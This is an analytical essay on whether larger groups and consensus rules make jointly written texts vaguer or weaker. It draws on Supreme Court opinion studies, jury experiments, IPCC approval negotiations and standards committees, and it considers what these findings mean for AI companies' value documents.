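Staton and Romero tested parts of this on 292 remedies that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered in 45 cases between 2005 and 2009. One order they classed as clear was to pay $75,000 for each of 37 people killed, while one they classed as vague was to create a human rights training programme for police and prison staff, with few details given. The court was less likely to write clearly when the task needed policy expertise, as the model predicts. According to the court's own records, governments complied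 with 40% of the clear orders and 14% of the vague ones. Some of that gap may exist because paying money is easier than retraining a police force.

The uncertainty argument carries over to AI companies fairly well. Claude's constitution mostly favors judgment over strict rules for a similar reason. The argument about defiance fits less well, because a company that writes its own rules has no separate government to defy it. But the company might still choose vague wording to make its own later failures harder to prove, or to keep its options open. A single author could write vaguely for any of these reasons.

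### What pushes groups towards precision

People who distrust each other have good reason to want details. The member at 6 in the model shouldn't count a vague clause as a 6 if the member at 2 will do only the minimum it requires. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue that shared norms make incomplete contracts workable because they reduce the fear of exploitation. By the same logic, parties without shared norms should want more of the terms in writing.

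Some evidence supports this fear. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding text on national human rights institutions. States had almost no chance to weaken the text, so its flexible wording wasn't concentrated in the most controversial parts, where it often appears in other agreements. Across 107 countries, both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states ignored the flexible ones or put less effort into them. A negotiator who knew this would be less willing to accept "appropriate" as a compromise.

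Still, distrust doesn't always lead to precision. Cold War rivals negotiated the Helsinki Final Act, the vaguest of the 76 founding treaties in the earlier word count. Perhaps they wanted precision but couldn't agree on precise terms.

A larger group also has more readers to catch mistakes. If each reader has a 10% chance of noticing that a sentence is ambiguous, and they read independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten readers will notice. This helps when the ambiguity is accidental. If the drafters intended it, a reader who points it out may only confirm that the sentence is as ambiguous as they wanted.

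A veto can even lead to a clearer text. The journalist Jeff McMahon reports that negotiators of the Paris climate agreement considered "decarbonization", "climate neutrality", "carbon neutrality" and "net-zero emissions", but somebody rejected each term. They eventually promised "a balance between anthropogenic emissions by sources and removals by sinks", which is longer than any of those terms but spells out what they meant. Biniaz concluded that negotiators can sometimes agree by replacing a disputed term with an explanation of it.

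### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that evidence can test, and some of them conflict:

- Under unanimity or consensus, larger groups should write less ambitious texts, but only if the new members include someone more reluctant than anyone already there. The range of views should therefore predict ambition better than the number of people.
- Under majority rule, group size should have much less effect on ambition.
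- If negotiators use vagueness to reach agreement, vague wording should be concentrated in the clauses they disagreed about most. If it comes from careless drafting, it should be scattered through the text.
- Successive drafts should become vaguer at the points where a member threatened to block, unless the group found a narrower rule or traded one clause for another. Trading should make the text longer.
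- If distrust makes parties insist on details, rivals should write more precisely than allies do on the same subject. If constructive ambiguity matters more, they should write more vaguely.
- Extra reviewers should remove accidental ambiguities and leave most of the deliberate ones.
- Lone authors should be vague where they are unsure which rule is best or want to keep their discretion, so texts by one person won't always be clearer than texts by groups.
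- When a group revises an existing text by consensus, it should find it hard to weaken the old commitments as well as to strengthen them.

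## Do larger groups write less clearly?

In the bargaining model, a new member changes the text only by changing what the group can agree on. In real groups, size alone may also matter, since ten people who agree about everything can still clutter a draft with suggestions. Testing this is hard because larger groups usually have a wider range of views and more members who can block the text. Few studies separate the effect of size from these other effects.

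The best measurements come from the US Supreme Court. After its nine justices vote on a case, one member of the majority writes an opinion explaining the decision. Others can join that opinion, and those who disagree can write dissents. The Court stays the same size but the number of justices who join an opinion varies, so researchers can compare thousands of texts of the same kind.

### Five justices or nine

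Owens and Wedeking (2011), in *Justices and Legal Clarity*, scored 5,799 opinions from 2,735 cases in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1983 to 2007 terms. They used a program to count the words in each opinion that fell into ten categories psychologists connect with complex thinking, then put the counts on a common scale and combined them into one score. Higher scores mean more complex opinions, which they treat as less clear. The average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 3.79.

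One of their examples is a 1990 case about which law courts should apply when Congress changes the law during a lawsuit. Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion told courts to apply the new law unless that would cause "manifest injustice" or Congress clearly intended otherwise. It scored 5.53. Antonin Scalia's separate opinion, which favoured a flat rule that such laws apply only to the future, scored −2.00.

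Owens and Wedeking expected larger majorities to write less clear opinions, because every justice who joins may want something changed. They quote Chief Justice William Rehnquist's remark that, with the necessary give and take, "doctrinal purity may be muddied in the process".

The results fit that expectation, but the effect is small. With the author, the subject and several other features of the case held constant, each additional justice in the majority was associated with a score 0.107 points higher, meaning a less clear opinion. Opinions with a bare majority of five were the clearest, with a predicted score of 1.08, compared with 1.53 for unanimous opinions.

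That gap is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the overall spread, a randomly chosen unanimous opinion would be more complex than a randomly chosen five-justice one about 53% of the time. Other differences were much larger:

| Comparison | Difference in complexity score |
|---|---|
| Unanimous majority instead of five justices | 0.45 higher |
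| Opinion that alters a precedent instead of leaving it alone | 0.92 higher |
| Criminal procedure case instead of the baseline subjects | 1.25 lower |
| Majority opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg instead of Stephen Breyer | 3.23 higher |
| Scalia's dissents instead of Scalia's majority opinions | 2.69 lower |

The last row compares simple averages, while the other rows come from the regression. Scalia had the largest gap, but all 17 justices in the sample wrote clearer dissents than majority opinions. Even O'Connor, who was often the Court's median member, had a gap of about 2.2 points. Dissents also became 0.106 points clearer for each justice who moved from the dissenting side to the majority, so the pattern appears on both sides of the Court.

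Writing for a group may explain only part of the gap between dissents and majority opinions. Scalia described being able to write "solely for oneself" as a great pleasure, but dissenters also have an easier job because they don't have to lay down a rule that lower courts can apply. Justices also choose which cases to dissent in.

Dissents also differ in tone. According to BYU News' *Supreme Court justices subconsciously attack when they lose*, a study of 526 opinions from 2006 to 2009 found that Anthony Kennedy's use of intensifiers, words that add emphasis, nearly tripled in dissent. Owens and Wedeking count words such as "clearly" and "absolutely" as signs of simpler thinking, so an indignant dissent can get a better clarity score without being more precise.

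### Is complexity the same as vagueness?

Cognitive complexity is the degree to which a writer recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. It is different from vagueness. "Companies must take appropriate care" is simple but vague, because it leaves "appropriate" undefined. "Companies must run this test before release, except on models too small to pass it, because small models have caused no accidents" is more complex, with a rule, an exception and a reason, but it is much easier to apply.

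Owens and Wedeking's score is meant to measure only the clarity of an opinion's ideas, not its readability or the consistency of the Court's doctrine over time. Two of its ten categories overlap with hedging, since one counts words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" and another counts "should", "would" and "could". None was designed to catch words like "appropriate" and "reasonable", which the treaty researchers counted.

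The score itself also has a problem. According to the appendix, tentative words raise complexity, but the formula printed below that explanation subtracts them. The formula and the explanation give opposite signs for six of the ten categories. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, words such as "perhaps" would make an opinion count as clearer, and the scores would be hard to interpret.

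Budziak and Lempert (2023), in *Aesthetic Preferences and Policy Preferences as Determinants of US Supreme Court Writing*, add that the original coding manual for cognitive complexity warns against scoring it by counting words. They measured readability instead, calculating the Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 4,518 majority opinions from 1955 to 2008. This measure is related to the Flesch Reading Ease score and estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs.

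The two measures rank some justices in nearly opposite ways. Scalia and David Souter are among the clearest writers in Owens and Wedeking's results but among the five least readable in Budziak and Lempert's. Ginsburg writes the most complex opinions by the first measure but is among the five most readable justices by the second. A claim that larger groups write "less clearly" therefore depends heavily on what the researcher counted.

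### Later studies of the Court

Budziak and Lempert tested 13 features of a case that might make an opinion easier or harder to read. Only three had the expected effect, and neither the size of the majority nor its ideological diversity was among them. They had predicted that larger majorities would write more readably, citing earlier research showing that authors with small majorities receive more requests from colleagues and accept more of them. That prediction is the reverse of what Owens and Wedeking found, so the result isn't quite a failure to replicate their finding.

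They then compared a case in which all 13 features favoured clear writing with one in which they all discouraged it. The predicted difference, about a seventh of a grade level, was not statistically significant. The justices differed far more from one another. William Douglas's writing was almost three and a half grade levels easier to read than Souter's, and 168 of the 231 possible pairs of justices differed significantly. Budziak and Lempert think personal taste in writing is the most likely explanation.

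None of these researchers studied AI companies. If something similar is true of them, the style of a model specification could depend more on who drafts it than on how many colleagues approve it.

The studies disagree more sharply about unanimous opinions. Owens and Wedeking found that these were the most complex. Gruenfeld (1993), in *Status and Integrative Complexity in Decision-Making Groups*, found that unanimous opinions and dissents were less complex than majority opinions in divided cases. If adding people made the text less clear, opinions joined by nine justices should have been more complex than those joined by six or seven, but in Gruenfeld's results they weren't.

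Gruenfeld also ran a laboratory experiment in which newly formed groups worked on a judicial decision. Members of majorities again showed more complex thinking than members of minorities or unanimous groups. The effect was the same whether they gave their views publicly or privately, so it can't have come only from choosing words to please colleagues. People who know that someone disagrees with them may consider more sides of the question.

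Rice (2015), in *Issue Divisions and U.S. Supreme Court Decision Making*, offers another reason to look outside the majority. Rice used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together, to estimate how much of each majority opinion from 1955 to 2009 dealt with each topic. The next step was to calculate how concentrated the opinion was:

concentration = (sum of the squared topic shares − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

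Here k is the number of topics in the model. With 25 topics, an opinion entirely about one of them scores 1, and an opinion split evenly between two scores 0.48.

Majority opinions were less concentrated on a few topics in cases with more dissents, even after Rice controlled for the size of the majority. This could be because cases with many issues give justices more to disagree about, so Rice also examined the dissents. Dissents differed more in topic from the majority opinion when the dissenter was ideologically further from the nearest member of the majority, but distance from the opinion's author made no significant difference. This is consistent with dissenters trying to win over a wavering colleague by raising new issues that the author then has to answer. Covering more topics doesn't make an opinion vague, but these results show how people who never agreed to a text may still shape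 it.

The text can also affect the size of the group. Zilis and Wedeking (2020), in *The Sources and Consequences of Political Rhetoric*, studied opinions from 1946 to 2011 and found that harsher language in majority opinions led to smaller majorities. They used a statistical method intended to separate this effect from the effect of the majority's size on the language. A blunt opinion might have only five votes because it is blunt. This could explain some of Owens and Wedeking's correlation, although harshness isn't the same as clarity.

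### Headcount, diversity and the power to block

The Court studies mostly measure how many people endorse a text. One justice is responsible for each majority opinion, whether four or eight others join it, so the result may not apply to a document that dozens of people write together.

Owens and Wedeking checked diversity separately, using the spread of the justices' ideology scores within the majority, and found no significant effect on clarity. This counts against their explanation that larger majorities write less clearly because they contain more varied views. It isn't decisive, since two justices with similar scores can still disagree about how broad a rule should be or how to explain it.

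None of the studies directly measures the power to block, but on the Court that power shrinks as the majority grows. Any member of a five-justice majority can deprive the opinion of its majority by leaving, whereas a unanimous opinion can lose four justices and still have five votes. If individual vetoes were the main cause of unclear writing, five-justice opinions should be the least clear, but Owens and Wedeking found them the clearest.

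This may be because the justices who wanted softer wording had already left the five-justice majorities, or because authors trying to keep a decision unanimous make concessions they don't strictly need to make. The unanimous cases may also differ in ways that the controls miss. The finding is poor evidence about diplomats who can each veto a declaration, because each additional country adds a veto.

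### Constitutional assemblies

The idea that one author writes more coherently is old. In 1637 Descartes argued that Sparta had prospered because one man devised all its laws, so that they worked towards the same end, even though some of them were strange. Modern constitution-making offers a huge range of group sizes. *Constituent Assemblies*, a collection of comparative studies, begins with *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, which gives these examples:

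| Assembly | Members |
|---|---|
| Iceland, from 2010 | 25 |
| United States, 1787 | 55 |
| Norway, 1814 | 112 |
| France, 1789 | About 1,200 |

The French assembly held most of its debates in full session, where they were chaotic. Gouverneur Morris, who had been a delegate in Philadelphia two years earlier, complained that speakers delivered prepared arguments and almost never answered one another. But a chaotic debate doesn't prove that the final text was unclear. Most large modern assemblies probably avoid the chaos by giving much of the work to committees. If so, the number of members is a poor guide to how many people wrote a clause.

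Large countries also tend to have larger assemblies, and they may have more issues to settle. A longer or less consistent constitution could reflect those issues more than the size of the assembly.

Kenya provides the clearest anecdote about excessive size. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) reviews an argument that the text lost coherence because the process was bloated, with more than 600 delegates and two bodies producing drafts. Even the former chair of Kenya's review commission pointed out that Uganda and South Africa had managed with 300. The proposed remedy was a smaller assembly that consulted the public more. That is sensible, but Kenya's two competing drafts could have caused inconsistencies even with far fewer delegates.

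There is very little evidence beyond such cases. Ginsburg and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically analysed constitutions for coherence. They used data on how 460 constitutions were adopted to compare the kinds of bodies involved, such as legislatures and specially elected assemblies, but didn't test the effect of a body's size.

They also set out two conflicting predictions. More participants mean more bargaining and borrowing, which could leave a constitution full of contradictions. But distrust among more diverse participants could make it more specific. Citizens submitted a reported 64,000 proposals for Brazil's 1988 constitution, which runs to more than 40,000 words. Researchers could read that length as a sign of precision or of incoherence, so counting words wouldn't show which prediction is right.

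Even with a good measure of clarity, it would be hard to show that the drafting process affects how clear a text is, because political leaders who have already agreed to share power may choose both an open process and a detailed text. For treaties, researchers have measured vagueness and found no significant association with the number of founding states after controlling for other features.

### Author teams and guideline panels

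Scientific papers offer a larger sample, and journals list their authors, but those lists include people who ran the equipment or supplied the data and may never have worked on the wording. Large teams are also more common in some fields than others, and vocabulary differs between fields, so if papers with more authors were harder to read, the subject could be the reason. Comparing papers by the same lead author on the same subject would help control for this.

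Panels that write clinical guidelines are closer to the groups that write AI value documents, since their members have to agree on what doctors should do. The main problem in comparing large and small panels is that they may be given different evidence. A health authority may appoint a larger panel for a disputed treatment, and that panel may write "consider" instead of "give" because the trials were weak. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to give the same trial results to panels of five and fifteen randomly assigned members, all using the same voting rule.

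## Does a consensus requirement weaken a text?

In the bargaining model, a unanimity rule let the most reluctant member limit how strong the text could be. Its members made proposals and voted on them, but unlike real negotiators, they never tried to change each other's minds. Laboratory experiments have tested how much the decision rule matters when people can talk. The best-known ones copy a jury, so the group chooses between two fixed verdicts and doesn't write a text.

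### Juries in the laboratory

A unanimous jury seems to protect innocent defendants, since any juror can prevent a conviction. Game theorists noticed a problem with this. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each of six jurors has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. One juror's clue points to innocence. That juror's vote changes the result only if the other five vote to convict, and if those five are following their own clues, the odds of guilt are:

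(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 30 to 1

So the juror does better by ignoring the clue and voting to convict. If enough jurors reason like this, a jury that must be unanimous could convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the prediction with groups of three and six people, who each saw a coloured ball from a jar instead of hearing evidence. Under unanimity, many people whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict, roughly as the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that larger groups would convict more innocent defendants, but they didn't. This may be because a group of six is more likely to include somebody who holds out.

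Some of those groups held a straw poll before voting, which is a very limited kind of discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without free discussion of the case. They tested both groups whose members wanted the same result and groups with conflicting interests. The three rules led to clearly different outcomes without discussion, but when people could talk, the differences shrank a lot and groups did better under every rule.

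Diplomats might not talk as usefully. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) shows mathematically that a unanimity rule can support completely honest debate only if everyone knows that all the members want exactly the same thing. Governments negotiating a climate text know that their aims differ. Their delegates also have instructions from home, which a good argument may not change.

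Unanimity and consensus can also lead to different results. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared unanimity with a rule under which the majority decides unless somebody vetoes, and the veto rule did better. The veto rule resembles consensus because a member with mild doubts can vote no without blocking the decision. The results suggested that the way experimenters described the veto affected how people voted, so a group's customs about when to block may matter as well as its written rule.

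None of these experiments can show whether consensus makes a text vaguer, because the jurors could not reword the verdict. They had to persuade somebody or give in, whereas drafters who disagree can also settle on vaguer wording. The experiments are better evidence about whether people share what they know, and they suggest that the formal rule matters less when people discuss the question first.

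### Why experts might understate a danger

Climate assessments are a closer comparison, because their writers have to agree on sentences and numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member countries, asks scientists to review the published research every few years. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that these assessments tend to err in the less alarming direction, a pattern they called "erring on the side of least drama".

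Brysse and colleagues start with IPCC predictions that proved too low. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that sea levels would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but from 1993 to 2006 they rose by 3.3 mm a year. In the summer of 2007, Arctic sea ice shrank below the IPCC's worst case. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release. Its first report, in 1990, erred in the other direction and predicted more warming than later occurred. But in the handful of earlier reviews they examined, Brysse and colleagues found more underestimates than overestimates.

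They also interviewed scientists about two cases. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A co-discoverer of the Antarctic ozone hole later suggested that climate scientists' best guesses for many scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published.

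The ozone case helps to explain why scientists might fear exaggeration more than understatement, but it offers little evidence about consensus, because a single agency issued the warning. The other case, the IPCC's 2007 report, is more relevant. The IPCC had to estimate how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels by 2100. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The drafters considered offering several rough estimates, or calling their figure a lower bound. In the end they did not forecast changes in how fast the ice would flow, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres, with caveats. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

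Several authors said in interviews that this was the best judgement they could make with the information they had, and they may be right. The later estimates also drew on newer research, so they don't reliably show what the same people would have written alone.

Some of the same researchers later gave consensus a larger role in the explanation. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, which summarises their book *Discerning Experts*, describes how scientists feel they need to speak with one voice because they worry that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Suppose most experts think a number is between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts the range from 1 to 10, so that becomes the consensus. In the ice sheet debate, the experts agreed about the long-term risk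 but not about whether the ice could disintegrate soon, so they reported only the long-term risk. The researchers found similar underestimates in assessments of acid rain and ozone, though they don't attribute every underestimate to consensus.

The argument that consensus weakens a text depends on where the experts disagree. If some thought the number was between 1 and 100 and others thought it was between 50 and 100, the range they all accepted would be 50 to 100, and the consensus would sound more alarming than many of their own views. Climate risks often have a long tail of unlikely but very bad outcomes, so climate experts probably disagree more often at the high end. Before applying the argument to a report on AI risks, one would need to check whether AI experts do too.

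The 2007 sea level estimate was also specific, giving a range to the nearest centimetre, but it left something out. Checking the text against lists of hedges and vague words would not detect that omission. Governments have also used omission to reach agreement. In 1990 they couldn't agree on a synthesis that the IPCC's chair had written from its first reports. According to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024), they seem to have agreed on a text only by combining long extracts from the summary on physical science with a few of the less contentious conclusions from the other reports.

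### Evidence that the summaries lean the other way

An IPCC report comes with a technical summary, which governments accept as a whole, and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers, which they approve line by line. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, found that the technical summary was the milder of the two, which suggests that consensus does not always make a text milder.

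One study examined how claims change between the IPCC's technical summary and its Summary for Policymakers, and again when newspapers report on the Summary for Policymakers. Language models scored about 114,000 matched pairs of claims across the two stages, covering all six IPCC assessments from 1990 to 2023 and ten major American and British news outlets. At both stages, the later text tended to emphasise the more severe end of its source while staying within the IPCC's accepted ranges. For example, if a technical summary gave a range of 20 to 60 cm, a Summary for Policymakers that emphasised 60 cm would count as more severe.

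Most of the shift came from this kind of emphasis. A smaller part came from dropping the IPCC's formal expressions of uncertainty, such as "likely", which means a probability above 66%. So a text that governments approved by consensus may have been slightly less hedged than the text it summarised.

Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC's use of extreme scenarios, describes the scoring in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* The models rated each pair from −2 to +2, where positive scores mean that the later text was more severe. Between the technical summary and the Summary for Policymakers, the average shift was 4% to 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, and newspapers added another 5% to 9%. An average shift of 13% would result if 26 of every 100 claims moved one step up the scale and the rest didn't move.

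The two groups of researchers measured different things, so Pielke goes too far in concluding that the results comprehensively refute the "least drama" claim. Brysse and colleagues mainly compared predictions with what later happened, while Galiani and colleagues compared texts with one another. A summary that emphasised the top of the 2007 sea level range would score as severe in the second kind of comparison, but it would still be an understatement if the sea rose by a metre. The 2007 assessment is a leading example for both sides. It left out the possible acceleration of the ice sheets, yet by Pielke's account its Summary for Policymakers showed the largest shift towards severity of all six.

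Different people may also have been responsible. Scientists could cut the high end of a range from the main report, and summary writers could then emphasise the highest figures that remain.

Even comparing the two summaries doesn't isolate the effect of consensus. The Summary for Policymakers is shorter and written for readers who need to know about risks, so its writers may have good reason to choose the higher figures. The scores also reflect both the authors' choices and the governments' changes. If the authors wrote a severe draft and the governments toned it down, the approved text could still be more severe than the technical summary. Separating those effects would require comparing successive drafts.

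Using language models to score the claims adds uncertainty. Scores from GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed the same pattern, although Gemini's were lower, so one model's quirks are unlikely to have produced the result. But models trained on similar text could share a bias, such as rating a sentence as alarming because it omits the low figure, even if the previous sentence gave it. The average shift was only 4%, so even a slight shared bias could matter.

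### The 2023 approval session

Records of the negotiations show more directly how an objection can change a sentence. In March 2023, delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the Summary for Policymakers of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. More than 650 people from 135 countries registered. The scientists controlled the drafting, so governments could propose wording but couldn't change their findings.

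On the Saturday evening, Denmark asked to add that electricity from solar and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Norway and Germany supported the request, and Germany called the sentence of "paramount" importance. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed the addition. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), the IPCC authors then proposed saying instead that maintaining high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. India objected that this favoured developed countries, and Finland said the message about solar and wind was essential, but the meeting approved the authors' version.

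The new sentence is weaker than Denmark's: it hedges the claim with "may", replaces "many regions" with "some regions and sectors", and leaves out solar and wind power. But Denmark had proposed its sentence as an addition to the draft, so the text still gained a sentence about the cost of staying with high-emission systems. Whether consensus weakened the text depends on whether we compare the result with the draft or with Denmark's proposal.

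Other disputes at the session suggest that blocking an addition was easier than removing something already there:

| Proposal | Supporters | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence on solar and wind | Denmark, Norway, Germany and Finland | Saudi Arabia | The authors wrote a weaker sentence |
| Add a figure showing how emissions lead to warming | France and 15 other countries | Saudi Arabia, India and China | The summary has no such figure |
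| Delete a sentence on how unusually high greenhouse gas concentrations are | India | 19 countries | The sentence stayed |
| Delete a figure on investment from the longer report | The United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland | China and Mexico | The figure stayed |

This is consistent with Hovi and Sprinz's argument about treaties that a veto protects whatever has already been proposed. When the scientists write the draft, a consensus rule can therefore help them as well as their critics. But it doesn't reliably protect their draft. One headline statement lost a reference to 2°C of warming, although Luxembourg questioned the deletion and China opposed it. Hughes observes more generally that the text must match the underlying report, which limits what governments can change but doesn't always stop them from making sentences vaguer or removing them.

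Some changes made the text stronger. Switzerland, for example, got "strong" emission reductions changed to "deep, rapid, and sustained" ones in a headline statement, although the delegates made the reverse change in a later paragraph.

The meeting finished 49 hours late. By the Sunday, no African delegates were left, and when Brazil's delegate had to leave, South America had none either. The remaining delegates informally agreed to avoid changing the text unless absolutely necessary, partly because changes would have been unfair to those who had gone. Delegations that had left could no longer block a passage, so the consensus on the last few passages was only among those who were able to stay.

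### What agreement costs in time

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe used records from the Internet Engineering Task Force to study the delays that conflict can cause under a consensus rule. The Task Force took increasingly long to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit from each standard. He compared the standards with documents that went through much the same process but didn't set standards, so companies had less reason to fight over them. Greater commercial involvement was associated with delays to the standards but not to the other documents.

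The Task Force used rough consensus throughout, so we can't tell from this how much faster a majority vote would have been. But it suggests that consensus is slow mainly when members have something to gain by holding out. If so, a company's staff might agree fairly quickly on how a model should format its answers, but take much longer to agree on a safety test that could delay a product.

The delay can also improve decisions. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of committees that keep gathering information until enough members vote for one of two options. In the model, rules closer to unanimity make committees deliberate longer and decide more accurately, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. A veteran participant in Interlaken similarly said the meeting perhaps took so long "because it is rigorous". But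 the model's committees are trying to choose the better of two options, whereas delegates can also spend their time arguing about how to make a sentence vaguer.

### Procedures that might soften the effect

One way to reduce the damage is to give a pen-holder all the drafting and let everyone else only criticise. Mediators call this a single negotiating text, or the one-text procedure. Vantage Partners' *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* (2002), a consultancy's guide, sets out the steps:

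1. The drafter interviews each party about its interests and worries, and not just its preferred wording.
2. The drafter writes a rough text and tells everyone that it isn't a proposal.
3. Each party explains what would be wrong with an agreement like this. The drafter doesn't defend the text or accept edits to it.
4. The drafter revises the text and asks again, until it stops improving or time runs out.
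5. The parties vote yes or no on the whole text, once.

In Interlaken, by contrast, delegates proposed edits and approved the summary piece by piece, so a government could oppose one sentence without putting the rest at risk. Under the one-text procedure, a party that dislikes a clause must decide whether to reject the whole text. The drafter also learns what each party cares about most, which makes it easier to find trades between clauses. But the procedure gives the drafter a lot of power, and if the final vote must be unanimous, the most reluctant party still limits what can pass.

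The evidence that the single-text procedure works is thin. The guide's example is a gas pipeline dispute settled after seven more rounds of drafting, and it is probably invented, since the drafter is an executive called Gus Gasman. Even in this example, not quite everyone agrees, and Gasman had asked only for "enough parties" to say yes. In the best-known real case, the Camp David talks of 1978, American mediators went through 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel reached an agreement. Its terms for Israel's withdrawal from Sinai were fairly specific, but those on Palestinian self-government left a great deal open. So a single text can get rivals to sign an agreement without settling the hardest question.

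Under rough consensus an objector needs an argument, so the rule should reduce the pressure to write vague sentences just to satisfy one member. Simcoe's results suggest that rough consensus doesn't prevent long delays when members' commercial interests conflict. The results cover how long standards took, not how they were worded, so they can't show whether the standards were clearer than they would have been under full consensus. Bouton and colleagues offer some indirect support for separating ordinary disagreement from a veto, but the groups in their experiment chose between fixed options instead of drafting text.

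A recorded reservation lets a member state its disagreement without holding up the text. The IPCC's 1991 rules already provided that, if members can't reach consensus, "differing views shall be explained, and, upon request, recorded". In 2023, for example, the United States wanted the investment figure removed, but the meeting kept it and the United States put its opposition on the record. We don't know whether the United States would have blocked the page without that option.

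The sentence on solar and wind is a less encouraging example. The meeting could have adopted Denmark's wording and recorded Saudi Arabia's objection, but the authors offered a softer sentence. They may have wanted the summary to represent every government's view. *Discerning Experts* recommends that scientists explain their disagreements instead of treating consensus as a goal. Disagreement would then be recorded before governments get involved. For example, an assessment could report the range from 1 to 10, add that some experts think the number could reach 100, and give their reasons.

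## What changes during rounds of review?

Researchers who compared whole drafts with the published versions found that review mostly made texts longer and changed the amount of hedging much less. Individual sentences can still become more hedged. In Interlaken, for example, the sentence comparing the costs of high- and low-emission systems gained a "may" after Saudi Arabia objected.

### Eight climate summaries, before and after

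Governments send written comments on a draft of each IPCC summary, and scientists then revise it over weeks or months before the plenary session that approves it. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the draft that governments had commented on with the final text for all eight summaries in the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014.

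Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. The four from the fifth assessment went from an average of about 8,300 words to about 10,500. Mach and colleagues also measured some passages in those four that were politically sensitive or had attracted press attention:

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Warming observed so far | 132 | 217 |
| The supposed "hiatus" in warming | 54 | 128 |
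| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective (impacts summary) | 445 | 593 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective (synthesis summary) | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |

Most of these passages got longer, and two more than doubled in length. This fits the prediction that negotiators who trade clauses will write longer texts. But scientists who answer questions by adding explanations would also write longer texts, and word counts can't distinguish between these two causes.

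When governments couldn't agree on text, it was cut. The summary that lost two-thirds of its section on international cooperation also lost three figures and ten figure panels that sorted countries' emissions by region or income. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) think governments very likely feared that such groupings would set a precedent for which countries have to cut emissions or pay.

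Sensitive subjects didn't always lead to cuts, though. Two of the summaries had a box on the objective of the climate convention. One plenary discussed its box at length and approved a longer version, while the other box was removed. Mach and colleagues think the way the chairs run a meeting strongly affects such outcomes.

They also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The result was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six summaries, but 0.47 and 0.33 for the two whose plenaries were especially tense. The tension may have caused the cuts, or the scientists may have rewritten those two drafts so heavily beforehand that governments struggled to follow the changes, which made the meetings tense.

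### 886 revisions to one summary

For the 2014 summary on climate impacts, Mach and colleagues catalogued every change, 886 in all. The scientists had made 598 of them before the plenary, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the plenary. The researchers gave each change up to two purposes, from a list of eleven. These are the main ones, as shares of all the purposes at each stage:

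| Purpose of the change | Before the plenary | In the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

Governments do not appear to have used the plenary mainly to add hedges. In the last row, changes in the degree of qualification account for 55 of 1,196 purposes (4.6%) before the plenary and 34 of 576 (5.9%) during it, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of those 34 may also have removed a hedge, because the category covers changes in either direction.

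The plenary did lengthen the text. It accounted for about a third of the changes but 46% of the added words. Governments often wanted examples that mattered to them, and the scientists could fit these into tables fairly easily.

The plenary could have changed the message despite the low figure for qualification. A drafter can make a finding milder by moving it down a paragraph or placing a reassuring finding beside it, and the coders would presumably have counted those changes under emphasis or balance. Changes in both categories became more common in the plenary, but we can't tell from the percentages whether they made the text milder or stronger. There is a separate dispute over whether consensus makes the IPCC's message milder overall, and the evidence is mixed.

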